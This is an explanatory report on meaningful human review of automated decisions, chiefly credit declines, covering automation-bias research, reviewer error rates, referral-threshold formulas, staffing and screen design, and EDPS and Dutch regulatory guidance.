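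Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke a rule about what counts as a valid answer, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Each rate comes from very few tables, so different tables could easily change the exact numbers, but the gap is large. A claims handler would probably notice that software had read a repair bill of 1,540 euros as 1,450. She could more easily miss that it had applied an exclusion from the wrong policy, and the customer might lose the whole claim as a result.

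Wrong figures did not seem to slow participants down. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 seconds on correct ones.

Reviewers may also not know that they have missed an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that didn't show. Participants were often highly confident while they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and some misread evidence of it. The sample is small and programming differs from credit decisions, but the study suggests that managers will learn little about how well reviewers catch errors by asking them how confident they feel.

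*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent's work. Participants missed small errors that had large consequences. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

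### Reviewing debt claims in Los Angeles

When a debtor doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can order payment by default, but it must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Court attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes for each case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 92 requests from companies that had bought consumer debts. The court had granted all 92 after ordinary human review without AI, but six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

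The researchers then randomly assigned 66 law students to review such cases with or without an AI assistant. The assistant checked seven requirements and recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each, with supporting quotations from the case file. Students who had the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and took 26% less time.

Most of the gain came where students had to search many pages for one fact. One such requirement was evidence of the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt. Unaided students judged it correctly 86% of the time, the assistant alone 94%, and students with the assistant 95%. Students with the assistant also raised fewer false alarms. On this requirement, 57% of their rejections were right, compared with 30% for unaided students.

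Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but on each requirement they accepted a few wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had answered correctly.

Reviewing was easier in the trial than it is in a court, because students had up to ten minutes a case, 80 minutes of training and a checklist that the court doesn't normally use. Few cases were defective, so the catch rates for particular defects are rough. Even so, the trial suggests that people review well when they can verify an answer faster than they could find it themselves. A bank could make this possible for a decline based on income by showing the reviewer the relevant line on the payslip. This is much harder when the reason is a score built from dozens of weighted characteristics, because no page in the file shows whether the score is right.

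### Compared with the system alone

Whether a reviewer helps depends on what the organisation would do without one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they tested older systems.

People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations). But they did worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.23). That gap was slightly larger on tasks where they had to choose from a fixed set of options, as a credit reviewer does (*g* = −0.27).

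The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One of the pooled experiments shows both patterns. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

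The first comparison is reassuring for a lender that gives a model to previously unaided staff. The second is more relevant to a lender that starts requiring staff to approve automatic declines, because its alternative is the model alone. If the model predicts repayment better than its staff do, requiring their approval may well make the lender's decisions less accurate on average.

People working with an AI system don't always do worse than the system alone. In the Los Angeles trial, the assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, but students using the assistant slightly outscored it on six. Those differences weren't statistically significant. The pooled experiments also varied enormously, and researchers chose the tasks, which may not resemble practical uses. Two popular remedies, showing the AI's confidence and explaining its answer, made no significant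 difference on average.

There is less evidence from real decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on American judges who receive a computed score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. The scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override them, and there is little evidence about when this improves the decision. Courts can therefore use a good model with willing judges for years without anyone knowing whether the combination works.

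### When the system discriminates

Fairness, as well as accuracy, is a reason for having a reviewer. The EU's Court of Justice has linked human intervention to fairness, including in *SCHUFA*. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, argues that this link needs further reflection, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested the link directly.

For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had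 done.

Some professionals chose without recommendations. Others got recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't help much. Participants were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Those who chose without a system somewhat favoured women. Those using the fair system showed no such preference, and those using the generic system discriminated against women. The generic system also shifted choices against Italians, while the fair one didn't remove the existing nationality bias.

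Participants didn't follow either system closely. They chose the applicant with the higher grade only about 55% of the time, even when that grade was well above the other applicant's. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and not automation bias. But the systems' weak influence was evidently enough to reverse the direction of the discrimination. A bank therefore can't infer from constant overrides that its staff are filtering out the model's bias.

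The set-up differs from lending in that professionals chose between two people instead of approving or refusing one, and the loan was worth 4.30 euros. Following either system would have earned most of them more money, so those with the generic system had a financial reason to follow it. Real banks have that incentive too. Participants who volunteered for follow-up interviews put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

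### Why errors get past reviewers

The best-known evidence on automation bias comes from *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The participants were 80 undergraduates fulfilling a course requirement, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as flight crews.

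Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half had a computer's help and knew that the gauges were always right but the computer sometimes wasn't. Of 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

Students with the computer missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the computer also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, even though checking the instruments would have exposed the errors. On average they guessed that the computer was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they hadn't simply overestimated it. Telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes therefore probably isn't enough to make them look for them.

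The same students did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without the computer, because the computer helped on the many events where it was right. The overall score alone would therefore make the arrangement look successful.

An omission error is missing a problem that the system also missed, and a commission error is following the system's wrong instruction. A credit reviewer makes a commission error when she approves a wrong decline, and an omission error when she lets through an unaffordable credit limit because no alert appeared. The two errors may need different remedies. In a study of two-person crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that two people were no better than one at avoiding either.

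Experienced professionals also miss a system's errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Afterwards they said that such a warning alone wouldn't be enough to diagnose a fire. Skitka's group suggested that this happens because people avoid mental effort, slack off when they share a job with the computer, and treat the computer as an authority.

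The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the bias persists with newer tools and appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. It cites the crowdworker experiment among its evidence, but every figure in that experiment carried an AI label, so the results can't show whether participants were more lenient than they would have been with a colleague's figures.

**Falling vigilance.** Reviewers can become less attentive when errors are rare, because they seldom find one. If 5% of the lender's proposed declines are wrong, a reviewer opens 19 correct ones for every wrong one. In the Los Angeles trial, unaided students caught 91% of the most common kind of defect, which occurred in 32 of 204 reviews, and half of the rarest kind, which occurred in six. This is only weak evidence that people miss more errors when they are rare, because the rarest defect was also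 hard to assess and six cases are very few. Tedium probably contributes too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

**Loss of skill.** A reviewer who hasn't decided an application from scratch for three years has less to compare the system's answer with. Faas and colleagues list this de-skilling among the possible side effects of automation. The experiments above lasted minutes or hours, so they can't show how quickly reviewers lose skill or how much the loss matters. An organisation that has automated most of its decisions should still take the possibility seriously, because the staff who remember how to make them will eventually leave.

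**Anchoring** can distort the judgement of even a careful reviewer, who starts from the system's answer and adjusts too little. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggested categories. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. The EDPS treats this as automation bias, though anchoring would produce the same result.

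People sometimes agree with a system's wrong answer because the case is hard, and they would have made the same mistake without seeing that answer. *From Text to Trust* (2025) deals with this by counting how often people who never saw the AI's recommendations made the same mistakes. If unaided staff wrongly refuse 30% of a set of difficult applicants, and staff who see the model's wrong recommendation refuse 45%, the recommendation accounts for the 15-point difference.

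**Selective overrides.** Reviewers may override the system more often for some groups than for others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender whose model predicts, with low confidence, that an applicant will repay, and whose employee refuses the loan anyway. If employees do this more often to applicants from a minority, those applicants would have been better off with the model alone. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants' stated preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices, but no more with a system than without one. The reviewers therefore seem to have brought back the bias they would have had anyway, which is a problem if the model was meant to remove it.

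**Pressure to agree.** An employee who wrongly overrides a recommendation can't attribute part of the mistake to the system, as they could if they had accepted a wrong one. The EDPS notes that staff may hesitate to override a system for fear of what happens if it later proves right. A little extra work can also discourage overrides. Beck and colleagues required some participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. Those participants rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so they missed more errors but were no less accurate overall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, but it was only 0.75 pounds, far less than a bank could pay.

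### Green and Elish on the cost of weak oversight

Requiring human review may do harm if reviewers often miss errors. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, made this argument in a 2022 article that Wilson and colleagues quote. Policies on human oversight assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green finds no empirical support for this assumption. The policies therefore leave most of the harm in place. They also make flawed systems look acceptable, so agencies can adopt systems they would otherwise have had to repair or reject. When a system hurts somebody, the agency can blame the human who was supposed to stop it, which Green calls a "loophole".

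A lender's credit committee might reject a model that wrongly declines 200 people a month, but accept the same model if trained staff must approve every decline. If those staff catch 30% of the errors, the lender still wrongly refuses 140 people each month and has stopped looking for a better model.

Courts and regulators have since narrowed the loophole. The Amsterdam court that ruled against Uber rejected largely symbolic human involvement, and the ICO's draft guidance requires reviewers to have real authority and training. But both standards concern whether a person took part properly, not whether she finds the errors. Green's argument still applies, because a conscientious reviewer could meet all five of the ICO's criteria and still miss most of the misapplied rules.

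Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes how a reviewer takes the blame when a system fails, even if she had little control over what went wrong. This protects the organisation and its technology, just as the front of a car absorbs a crash to protect the people inside.

The experiments illustrate her point. If about seven in ten people overlook a certain kind of error, disciplining the reviewer who happened to be on duty won't keep others from missing it. If the organisation punishes bad overrides more readily than bad approvals, discipline may even make matters worse by teaching other reviewers that disagreeing with the system is dangerous. The organisation can still fairly ask whether a reviewer opened the file, but it's much less fair to blame the reviewer for missing a fault that the screen didn't show.

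### Replies to the critics

Green's remedy is to require institutions to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting either. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* also argues for compulsory testing. It reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. It also gives examples of success, such as child welfare workers who corrected erroneous advice, so it calls for testing human oversight rather than ending it.

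By checking many decisions together, an institution can detect errors that a reviewer can't see in a single case. For example, one wrongly declined nurse looks like a judgement call, but 40 in a month suggest that the model misreads shift pay. These checks come too late for the first nurse, so they supplement individual review more than they replace it.

A second reply is that most failures come from bad review rather than from review itself. The Los Angeles trial supports this, as does *From Text to Trust*, where adapting the analysis that people saw made them more accurate at predicting income and reoffending. One version also led them to agree with wrong recommendations less often than people who never saw them. But plausible improvements often fail. The redesigned display for checking agents made reviewers faster and more confident but no more accurate, so a new screen needs a trial before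 anybody relies on it.

People sometimes have relevant information that the model lacks. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, a model uses recorded facts, *X*, to make a prediction, *f(X)*. A person's prediction is *g(X, U, ε)*, where *U* stands for relevant facts missing from the records and *ε* for noise, such as tiredness or an applicant's manner. The person improves on the model only if the gain from *U* outweighs the losses from *ε* and from any poorer use of *X*.

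Suppose an applicant missed three payments while she was in hospital and has since gone back to work. The credit file shows the missed payments, and her letter explains them. A reviewer who reads the letter has some *U*, meaning information beyond the score and the application form. A reviewer who sees only the score and the form has no *U* and can add little except noise to the decision.

HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of credit lending that human judgement matters most in ambiguous cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* adds that a lender's employee may supply context when the model's training data included few similar applicants. A small group of decision-makers can be more accurate and fairer than the model, but nobody has a reliable way to identify them beforehand. Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected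 more correct answers. Fewer than half of the participants in that study answered the questions about attitudes.

### From the laboratory to customer operations

Laboratory tasks probably overstate, in some respects, how well reviewers catch errors. Four of the seven figures that counted in the crowdworker experiment were wrong, and the flight computer failed on 12 events in 100. A reviewer at a bank may see far fewer errors over months of work, with more cases always waiting. The Los Angeles court let through all six fatally defective claims in the audited sample. It may be a better guide to that kind of work than the students who reviewed similar claims in one session.

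In other respects the experiments underestimate how well people catch errors. An experienced claims handler knows the products and can ask a colleague or phone the customer, while a crowdworker has only a table and a few rules. But every experiment has a known right answer, which a handler's cases often lack. Credit reviewers don't find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, so they can repeat the same mistake for years. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained about this lack of feedback.

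No organisation should therefore borrow a catch rate from these studies. It has to measure its own. What the studies can show is where to expect a reviewer to be useful. Faas and colleagues cite four general requirements: she needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own conduct, which fatigue can undermine, and the motivation to do the job properly. The experiments suggest some more specific conditions:

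- She knows something relevant that the system doesn't, or is better than the system at this kind of case.
- She can check the output against evidence in the time available.
- Disagreeing costs her no more than agreeing.
- Somebody else examines her overrides for patterns, including bias.

Not all of the lender's declines meet these conditions. A reviewer with the documents can find the mistake when the model declined someone because of an income figure or a disputed debt. But if the decline was based on a score alone and the file contains nothing else, a five-minute review will probably change very little. The lender then has to get the reviewer more evidence, perhaps by asking the applicant for it, or accept that the protection must come from a better model.

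## Designing and staffing the review

Reviewers catch more errors under some conditions than others, so the lender has to design the review queue, screen and staff rota to create the conditions that help. Two data protection authorities have published practical guidance. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* of May 2026 is a self-assessment for the EU's own institutions, and the EDPS says it isn't a formal test of compliance. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted in March 2025 on a draft guide, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), for any organisation that wants to show that a person really took part in a decision, so that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply.

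The final Dutch guide appeared on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the guide covers manageable workloads, genuine authority to override, training and monitoring override rates. The press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), gives the same four headings as the draft: people, technology and design, process, and governance. Neither authority's document is binding on banks, and the Dutch draft warns that not all its questions suit every process.

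### Which cases go to a reviewer

The lender's rule for high-stakes decisions already sends all 4,000 proposed declines to a person, and the model refers another 2,000 applications it can't settle. The lender now starts every approved customer on a small limit, so its 14,000 approvals can stay at level 4. Some approvals will still be mistakes, and the lender has to decide which approvals are worth reviewing.

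Let *p* be the probability that the automated outcome is wrong, *C* the cost of a wrong decision, *r* the cost of a review, and *m* the reviewer's miss rate, meaning the share of wrong outcomes that she lets through. Without a review, the expected cost of a case is *pC*. With one, the lender pays *r* every time and still bears *pmC* for the errors she misses. Referring the case is worthwhile if

*r* + *pmC* < *pC*, or *p* > *r* / (*C*(1 − *m*)).

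The right-hand side of the second inequality is the referral threshold. A twelve-minute review by someone who costs 30 euros an hour costs 6 euros. If a wrong decision costs 300 euros and the reviewer misses 40% of errors, the threshold is 6/180, or 3.3%. If she misses 80%, it is 6/60, or 10%. The lender should refer fewer cases to a weaker reviewer, because each review achieves less for the same cost. If a reviewer catches only 2% of errors, her reviews would just break even on cases certain to be wrong.

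*C* has to include what the customer loses. A lender that counts only its own lost interest will get a low *C* and a high threshold, and will conclude that hardly any decisions need review. Likewise, *r* should include what the customer loses by waiting.

Reviewers also overturn correct outcomes, and the formula so far ignores this. Let *w* be the share of correct outcomes that the reviewer overturns, and *D* the cost of each wrongful override. Referring a case then adds an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*wD*, and the threshold becomes

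*p* > (*r* + *wD*) / (*C*(1 − *m*) + *wD*).

If the reviewer misses 40% of errors and overturns 5% of correct outcomes, and each wrongful override also costs 300 euros, the threshold rises from 3.3% to 10.8%.

Suppose again that 200 of the 4,000 proposed declines are wrong. Without a review, they cost 60,000 euros a month. Reviewing all 4,000 costs 24,000 euros and leaves 80 wrong refusals, which cost another 24,000, so the review seems to save 12,000 euros a month. But if staff also make 190 wrongful overrides, as before, these cost 57,000 euros at 300 euros each, and the review loses 45,000 euros a month. It breaks even only if a wrongful override costs about 63 euros.

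The lender has to keep the review because its own rule requires one, and Article 22 may too. It can find out why staff overturn correct declines and reduce the losses from those mistakes, for example by setting an initial limit of 300 euros for customers whom a reviewer approves against the model's recommendation.

### Bad probabilities and harm without a price

The formula needs a calibrated *p*, meaning that among cases with a stated 5% chance of error, about 5% are wrong. The credit score doesn't supply this number. If the lender sets its cut-off where one applicant in ten would default, about nine in ten of those just below it would have repaid, yet refusing them follows the lender's policy. The lender therefore has to define "wrong", and could define it as an outcome that its own policy wouldn't support once somebody had checked the facts. The lender can then estimate *p* by having experienced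 staff review a sample of cases with all the documents.

A badly calibrated *p* does the most damage when the system gives a low error probability to decisions about a group it often gets wrong. Suppose the model treats agency nurses' overtime as regular pay and approves 200 of them, each with a stated error probability of 1%. If the true figure is 20%, 40 nurses get credit they can't afford, and none of their applications reaches the 3.3% threshold.

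The EDPS warns that organisations often assume a system will hand unusual cases to a person, when it does so only if somebody has built a mechanism for it. The lender should therefore refer cases to a reviewer when they meet a set condition, as well as on the basis of their score. One EDPS example, from welfare benefits, is an income record that conflicts with what the person declared. However, conditions catch only the kinds of cases that somebody anticipated.

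A random sample can reveal some problems that nobody anticipated. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests mixing randomly chosen people whom the algorithm didn't select with those it did, so that reviewers can't blindly trust the selection. The lender could add 300 random approvals a month to the queue. Reviewing them would take 60 hours at 12 minutes each and would also let the lender estimate the errors below its threshold. If a fault affected only 200 of 14,000 customers, about four of them would be in the sample, so a reviewer might well see the nurses' problem but could easily mistake it for a one-off.

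*C* can be even harder to estimate than *p*, because nobody can look up what it costs to refuse a card to someone whose boiler has just broken. With the other numbers as before and no wrongful overrides, the threshold is 10% if *C* is 100 euros and 0.33% if *C* is 3,000 euros, a range too wide to be much help.

The formula can be more useful in reverse, to calculate the value that a referral threshold places on a wrong decision. If the lender refers only cases with an error probability above 10%, it is in effect valuing a wrong decision at 100 euros. Directors can say whether that seems a reasonable value for the harm, even though they may have no opinion about the threshold. When a customer could lose something like a home or medical cover, the lender should not use the formula and should send the case to a person because the loss is so severe.

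### Who reviews

The EDPS wants an organisation to keep a matrix of the competences each role requires and to choose people qualified in the subject. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says a reviewer should have at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results, and asks whether the reviewer could make the decision without it. That question is also useful in job interviews, because a reviewer who couldn't decide an application from the documents alone has no basis for disagreeing with the model.

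People who understand both lending and statistics are scarce and expensive. The Dutch draft therefore suggests a "team in the loop", in which the people who decide cases work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. The lender could have one analyst on call for ten reviewers. But each team member may assume that another has checked a doubtful point, so one named person should still be responsible for each outcome.

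Reviewers also need some independence from the business's interests. In one of the Dutch examples, an intermediary that handles claims for insurers tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Even if these reviewers are skilled and have plenty of time, their review is worth little to policyholders. At the lender, reviewers shouldn't report to the head of sales, who wants approvals, or to the model's owner, who wants it to look accurate.

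The EDPS recommends compulsory training before staff start, with exercises based on cases the system is known to have got wrong. It cites research in which seeing failures during training reduced automation bias, although Skitka's study of two-person crews showed that training can help with one kind of error and not another. The Dutch draft would have trainers also cover unjustified reluctance to accept the algorithm's answer, and it cites an Austrian court ruling that organisations must train and instruct reviewers not to adopt results uncritically. The lender should revisit the training with every system update, as the EDPS advises, because a reviewer who learned last year that the model undervalues self-employed income may keep correcting for it after the provider has fixed the fault.

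The EDPS also recommends that reviewers sometimes decide without the system, and that they rotate between tasks so that they don't settle into a habit. Unaided decisions maintain reviewers' skills and show what they would decide without the system's influence. Rotation is harder to judge, because someone who moves every month may never learn to read a small firm's accounts. The lender might rotate reviewers between types of lending case and leave the fraud desk out of the rotation.

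Reviewers shouldn't pick their own cases. When Faas and colleagues asked people to check an AI's grading, one approach they liked was to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. A bank's reviewers would presumably be tempted to choose applications with clear, simple paperwork. The queue should assign cases, preferably in random order, because alphabetical order could mean that the same customers are always reviewed late in the day, when reviewers are tired.

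### Recommendation first or judgement first

Most review screens show the system's recommendation at the top. This is quick and can direct attention to the right place, as it did for the law students in Los Angeles. It also suits urgent work. An employee who reviews a frozen account at midnight shouldn't have to form her own theory of the transaction before she sees why the software froze the account.

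The drawback of showing reviewers the recommendation first is anchoring. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that people tend to latch on to whatever they see first, so a label like "potential fraudster" affects how they judge everything that follows. The alternative is to ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the recommendation. The EDPS describes radiology departments that encourage doctors to work this way, and suggests it for tasks that aren't urgent, partly because it makes automation bias easier to detect. If a reviewer changes "approve" to "decline" after seeing the model's answer, the log contains evidence that the model influenced her.

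There are good arguments against judgement first as well:

- It takes time. Two minutes per case to record a first judgement comes to 200 hours a month for 6,000 cases, or nearly two more reviewers.
- It may be beyond the reviewer. The EDPS points out that people often have no natural baseline for credit scoring, so she may be able to judge the documents but not the probability of repayment.
- It can anchor her to her own first impression, including a prejudiced one, and make her slow to accept a correction from a good model.

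Hiding the model's recommendation also fails if the reviewer can guess it. The lender's 4,000 declines sit in a queue called "proposed declines", so every reviewer knows the recommendation before opening a file. To hide it, the lender has to mix the declines with the 2,000 referrals and the 300 random approvals, and remove the queue's name from the screen. Even then, staff will soon work out that nearly two-thirds of the cases are proposed declines.

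A third arrangement splits the questions between person and machine. In a Dutch example, a delivery company's algorithm uses the customer's rating to decide whether a complaint needs investigation, while a reviewer judges whether the same complaint is specific and serious. The company decides only after both have finished. The lender could leave predicting repayment to the model and ask the reviewer whether the income figure is right and whether anything explains the missed payments, both of which she can check. Somebody still has to look at the whole case, because sensible answers to the separate questions can still lead to an absurd refusal.

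For the lender's declines, having reviewers judge the case before they see the model's recommendation seems worth the two minutes. The stakes are high, the customer can wait a day, and the documents allow a reviewer to form a view. The reviewer could first see the application, payslip and credit file, then choose "approve", "decline" or "unsure" and give the main reason. The screen would then lock that answer and show the model's recommendation with the factors that counted most. For fraud freezes, reviewers should see the recommendation first.

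### What else is on the screen

A reviewer learns very little from a score of 0.5 with no explanation, and no more from a thousand data points, because she can't take them in. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asks designers to put each number in context, such as by showing what a score is based on and how it compares with others. It also objects to using colour in ways that prejudge the case. Showing a risk score in red suggests guilt, even if the software has found only an unusual transfer.

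The EDPS wants reviewers to see plain-language reasons and a confidence score, but both can mislead. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS cites elsewhere, clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation. A confidence score helps a reviewer find doubtful cases, but it also encourages her to be less careful with the agency nurses. The lender could show reviewers the reasons and use the confidence score only to decide which cases to refer.

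The EDPS also recommends masking sensitive data that a reviewer doesn't need. This protects privacy and may reduce bias, since details such as nationality can't influence her if she doesn't see them. But masking can also hide information she needs. The Dutch draft describes a person whose address field is empty because the authorities protect the address. An algorithm may treat the blank as suspicious, and the reviewer can't correct this if her screen hides the reason. The system could hide such details at first, let her click to see them, and log each click.

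The reviewer also needs a way to correct the data. If she can only approve or decline, she can overturn a decision based on the wrong income but can't correct the income in the file, where the error will lower the customer's limit next year. The lender should test all this with the people who will use it, watching how long they take and what they overlook.

### How many reviewers the work needs

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that the right amount of time depends on the decision, but that less time makes human involvement less meaningful. The lender times its staff on test cases and settles on an average of 12 minutes per case. Opening the file and writing up the reasons take three of those minutes, which leaves nine for reading and judgement.

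The 4,000 proposed declines and 2,000 referrals therefore take 72,000 minutes (1,200 hours) a month. After leave, training, breaks and other duties, each reviewer has about 110 hours a month for cases. The lender needs 1,200/110 = 10.9 reviewers, so it hires 11.

Eleven reviewers are too few in practice. They have 1,210 hours between them, only ten more than the cases require, and if one is ill for a fortnight, about 275 cases are left undone. The 300 random approvals take another 60 hours, which is already enough to require a twelfth reviewer. Requests for larger limits would add more work.

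Suppose that the lender instead cuts the team to four. They have 440 hours, or 4.4 minutes per case.

| Reviewers | Hours a month | Minutes per case | Minutes for reading and judgement | Level of automation for declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1,210 | 12.1 | 9.1 | 2 |
| 8 | 880 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 2 |
| 4 | 440 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 2 |

The cut removes 64% of the staff but about 85% of the time for judgement, because opening files and writing reasons take as long as before. The software and procedure haven't changed, so the decision is still at level 2. But 84 seconds isn't enough to read a payslip and a credit file and form a view, so most reviewers will probably look at the recommendation and agree. That makes the approval gate a formality, and the refusals may well count in law as solely automated, like the nine-second approvals. The law firm DLA Piper describes how review can become "an evidentiary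 label rather than a meaningful safeguard".

The referral formula doesn't reveal a rise in missed errors either. A 4.4-minute review costs only 2.20 euros. If the miss rate has risen to 80%, the threshold (without wrongful overrides) is 2.2/60, or 3.7%, close to the 3.3% for careful reviews. Reviewing declines with a 5% error rate still appears worth the cost, although staff now stop 40 of the 200 wrong refusals each month, down from 120. The lender needs to track the number of errors it catches as well as the cost of catching them.

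Targets, like staffing cuts, can keep employees from reviewing decisions properly. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that recovered supposed welfare overpayments between 2016 and 2019, employees were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices. The EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded the number of notices.

Capping reviewers' workload is the obvious protection. The EDPS recommends a maximum for each shift, no other tasks during review, and breaks after decisions that are high-stakes or emotionally demanding. A reviewer with 110 hours over 20 working days can handle about 27 cases a day at 12 minutes each. Managers have to treat that figure as a maximum, because reviewers who believe they must reach it will hurry the difficult cases. A cap also causes delays. At this pace, four reviewers can finish 2,200 cases a month,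 so the backlog grows by 3,800, and those applicants wait for a card they may need.

The lender should therefore decide in advance what happens when the queue exceeds its capacity. It could borrow trained staff from another department, accept fewer applications, or ask applicants for missing documents before the model runs, which would reduce the number of referrals. It could also admit that it can't review every decline and, where the law allows, treat them as solely automated decisions, with all the duties that follow. It shouldn't let the time spent on each case shrink unnoticed. The register entry could read "level 2, at least 12 minutes per case on average, 11 reviewers", so that anyone who cuts the team has to change the entry too.

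### What a reviewer may do

The EDPS recommends that a reviewer's job description state that she may override the system, but formal permission isn't always enough. In the Polish job centres, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advisers rarely went against the algorithm. A handbook told them that the system recorded every change they made. One adviser recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct a person's category because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

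The lender needs to keep recording overrides so that it can find bad ones, but it can record agreements in the same way and make both equally easy to explain. The Dutch draft says that reviewers should be able to justify accepting an outcome as well as rejecting it. Many companies require a written reason only for a rejection, and in Beck and colleagues' study, even a little extra typing discouraged crowdworkers from rejecting figures.

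If reviewers must justify both answers, one minute of writing for each of 6,000 cases adds up to 100 hours, or most of a reviewer's month. Staff under pressure will paste the same sentence into every file, and a software team may offer to fill it in automatically. The lender can make the reasons harder to fake by asking for one fact from the documents that supports the outcome, such as "payslip confirms 1,800 euros; the application says 2,800". For low-stakes decisions, it may be better not to require a written reason for either answer.

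A reviewer can also ask the customer for information the model lacks, which is often the only way to get it. The Dutch draft points out that the request can itself be a burden. A customer who missed payments while she was in hospital may not want to send her medical letters to a bank, and the law restricts what the bank may do with them. Asking her by phone whether anything unusual happened that spring may be enough.

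Overriding one refusal at a time is a poor remedy for a fault that affects many customers. The EDPS therefore recommends "stop-the-line" authority, named after the power of factory workers to halt production. A reviewer who suspects a systemic fault can pause the system without being punished by the organisation. This allows a faster response, because the person who opens the files may notice the fault weeks before it appears in the monthly report.

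A mistaken stop delays customers and costs money. Pausing the lender's approvals would cause little disruption. It approves about 467 applications a day, so a two-hour pause would delay about 39 of them on average. Pausing fraud freezes could be much worse, since nothing would stop thieves for two hours. The lender could let any reviewer pause approvals or recommendations for two hours, after which a named manager must extend or lift the pause and record why. For freezes, the reviewer could instead switch the system to blocking individual transfers and leave the accounts open.

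Staff also need to know that they can use the pause in practice. If nobody has used it for two years, managers could run a drill. If the first person to use it gets a cool reception, others probably won't use it.

### Second reviewers and disagreements

For decisions with a legal effect or a high impact on people's rights, the EDPS recommends that more than one person review the case independently. The second reviewer can work in sequence, confirming or challenging the first reviewer's decision, or in parallel, without knowing that decision. Sequential review allows time for reflection and makes it clear who decided what, but the first decision may anchor the second reviewer, which parallel review avoids.

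Both are expensive. A second 12-minute review of all 4,000 declines takes another 800 hours a month and raises the team from 11 to 19 people.

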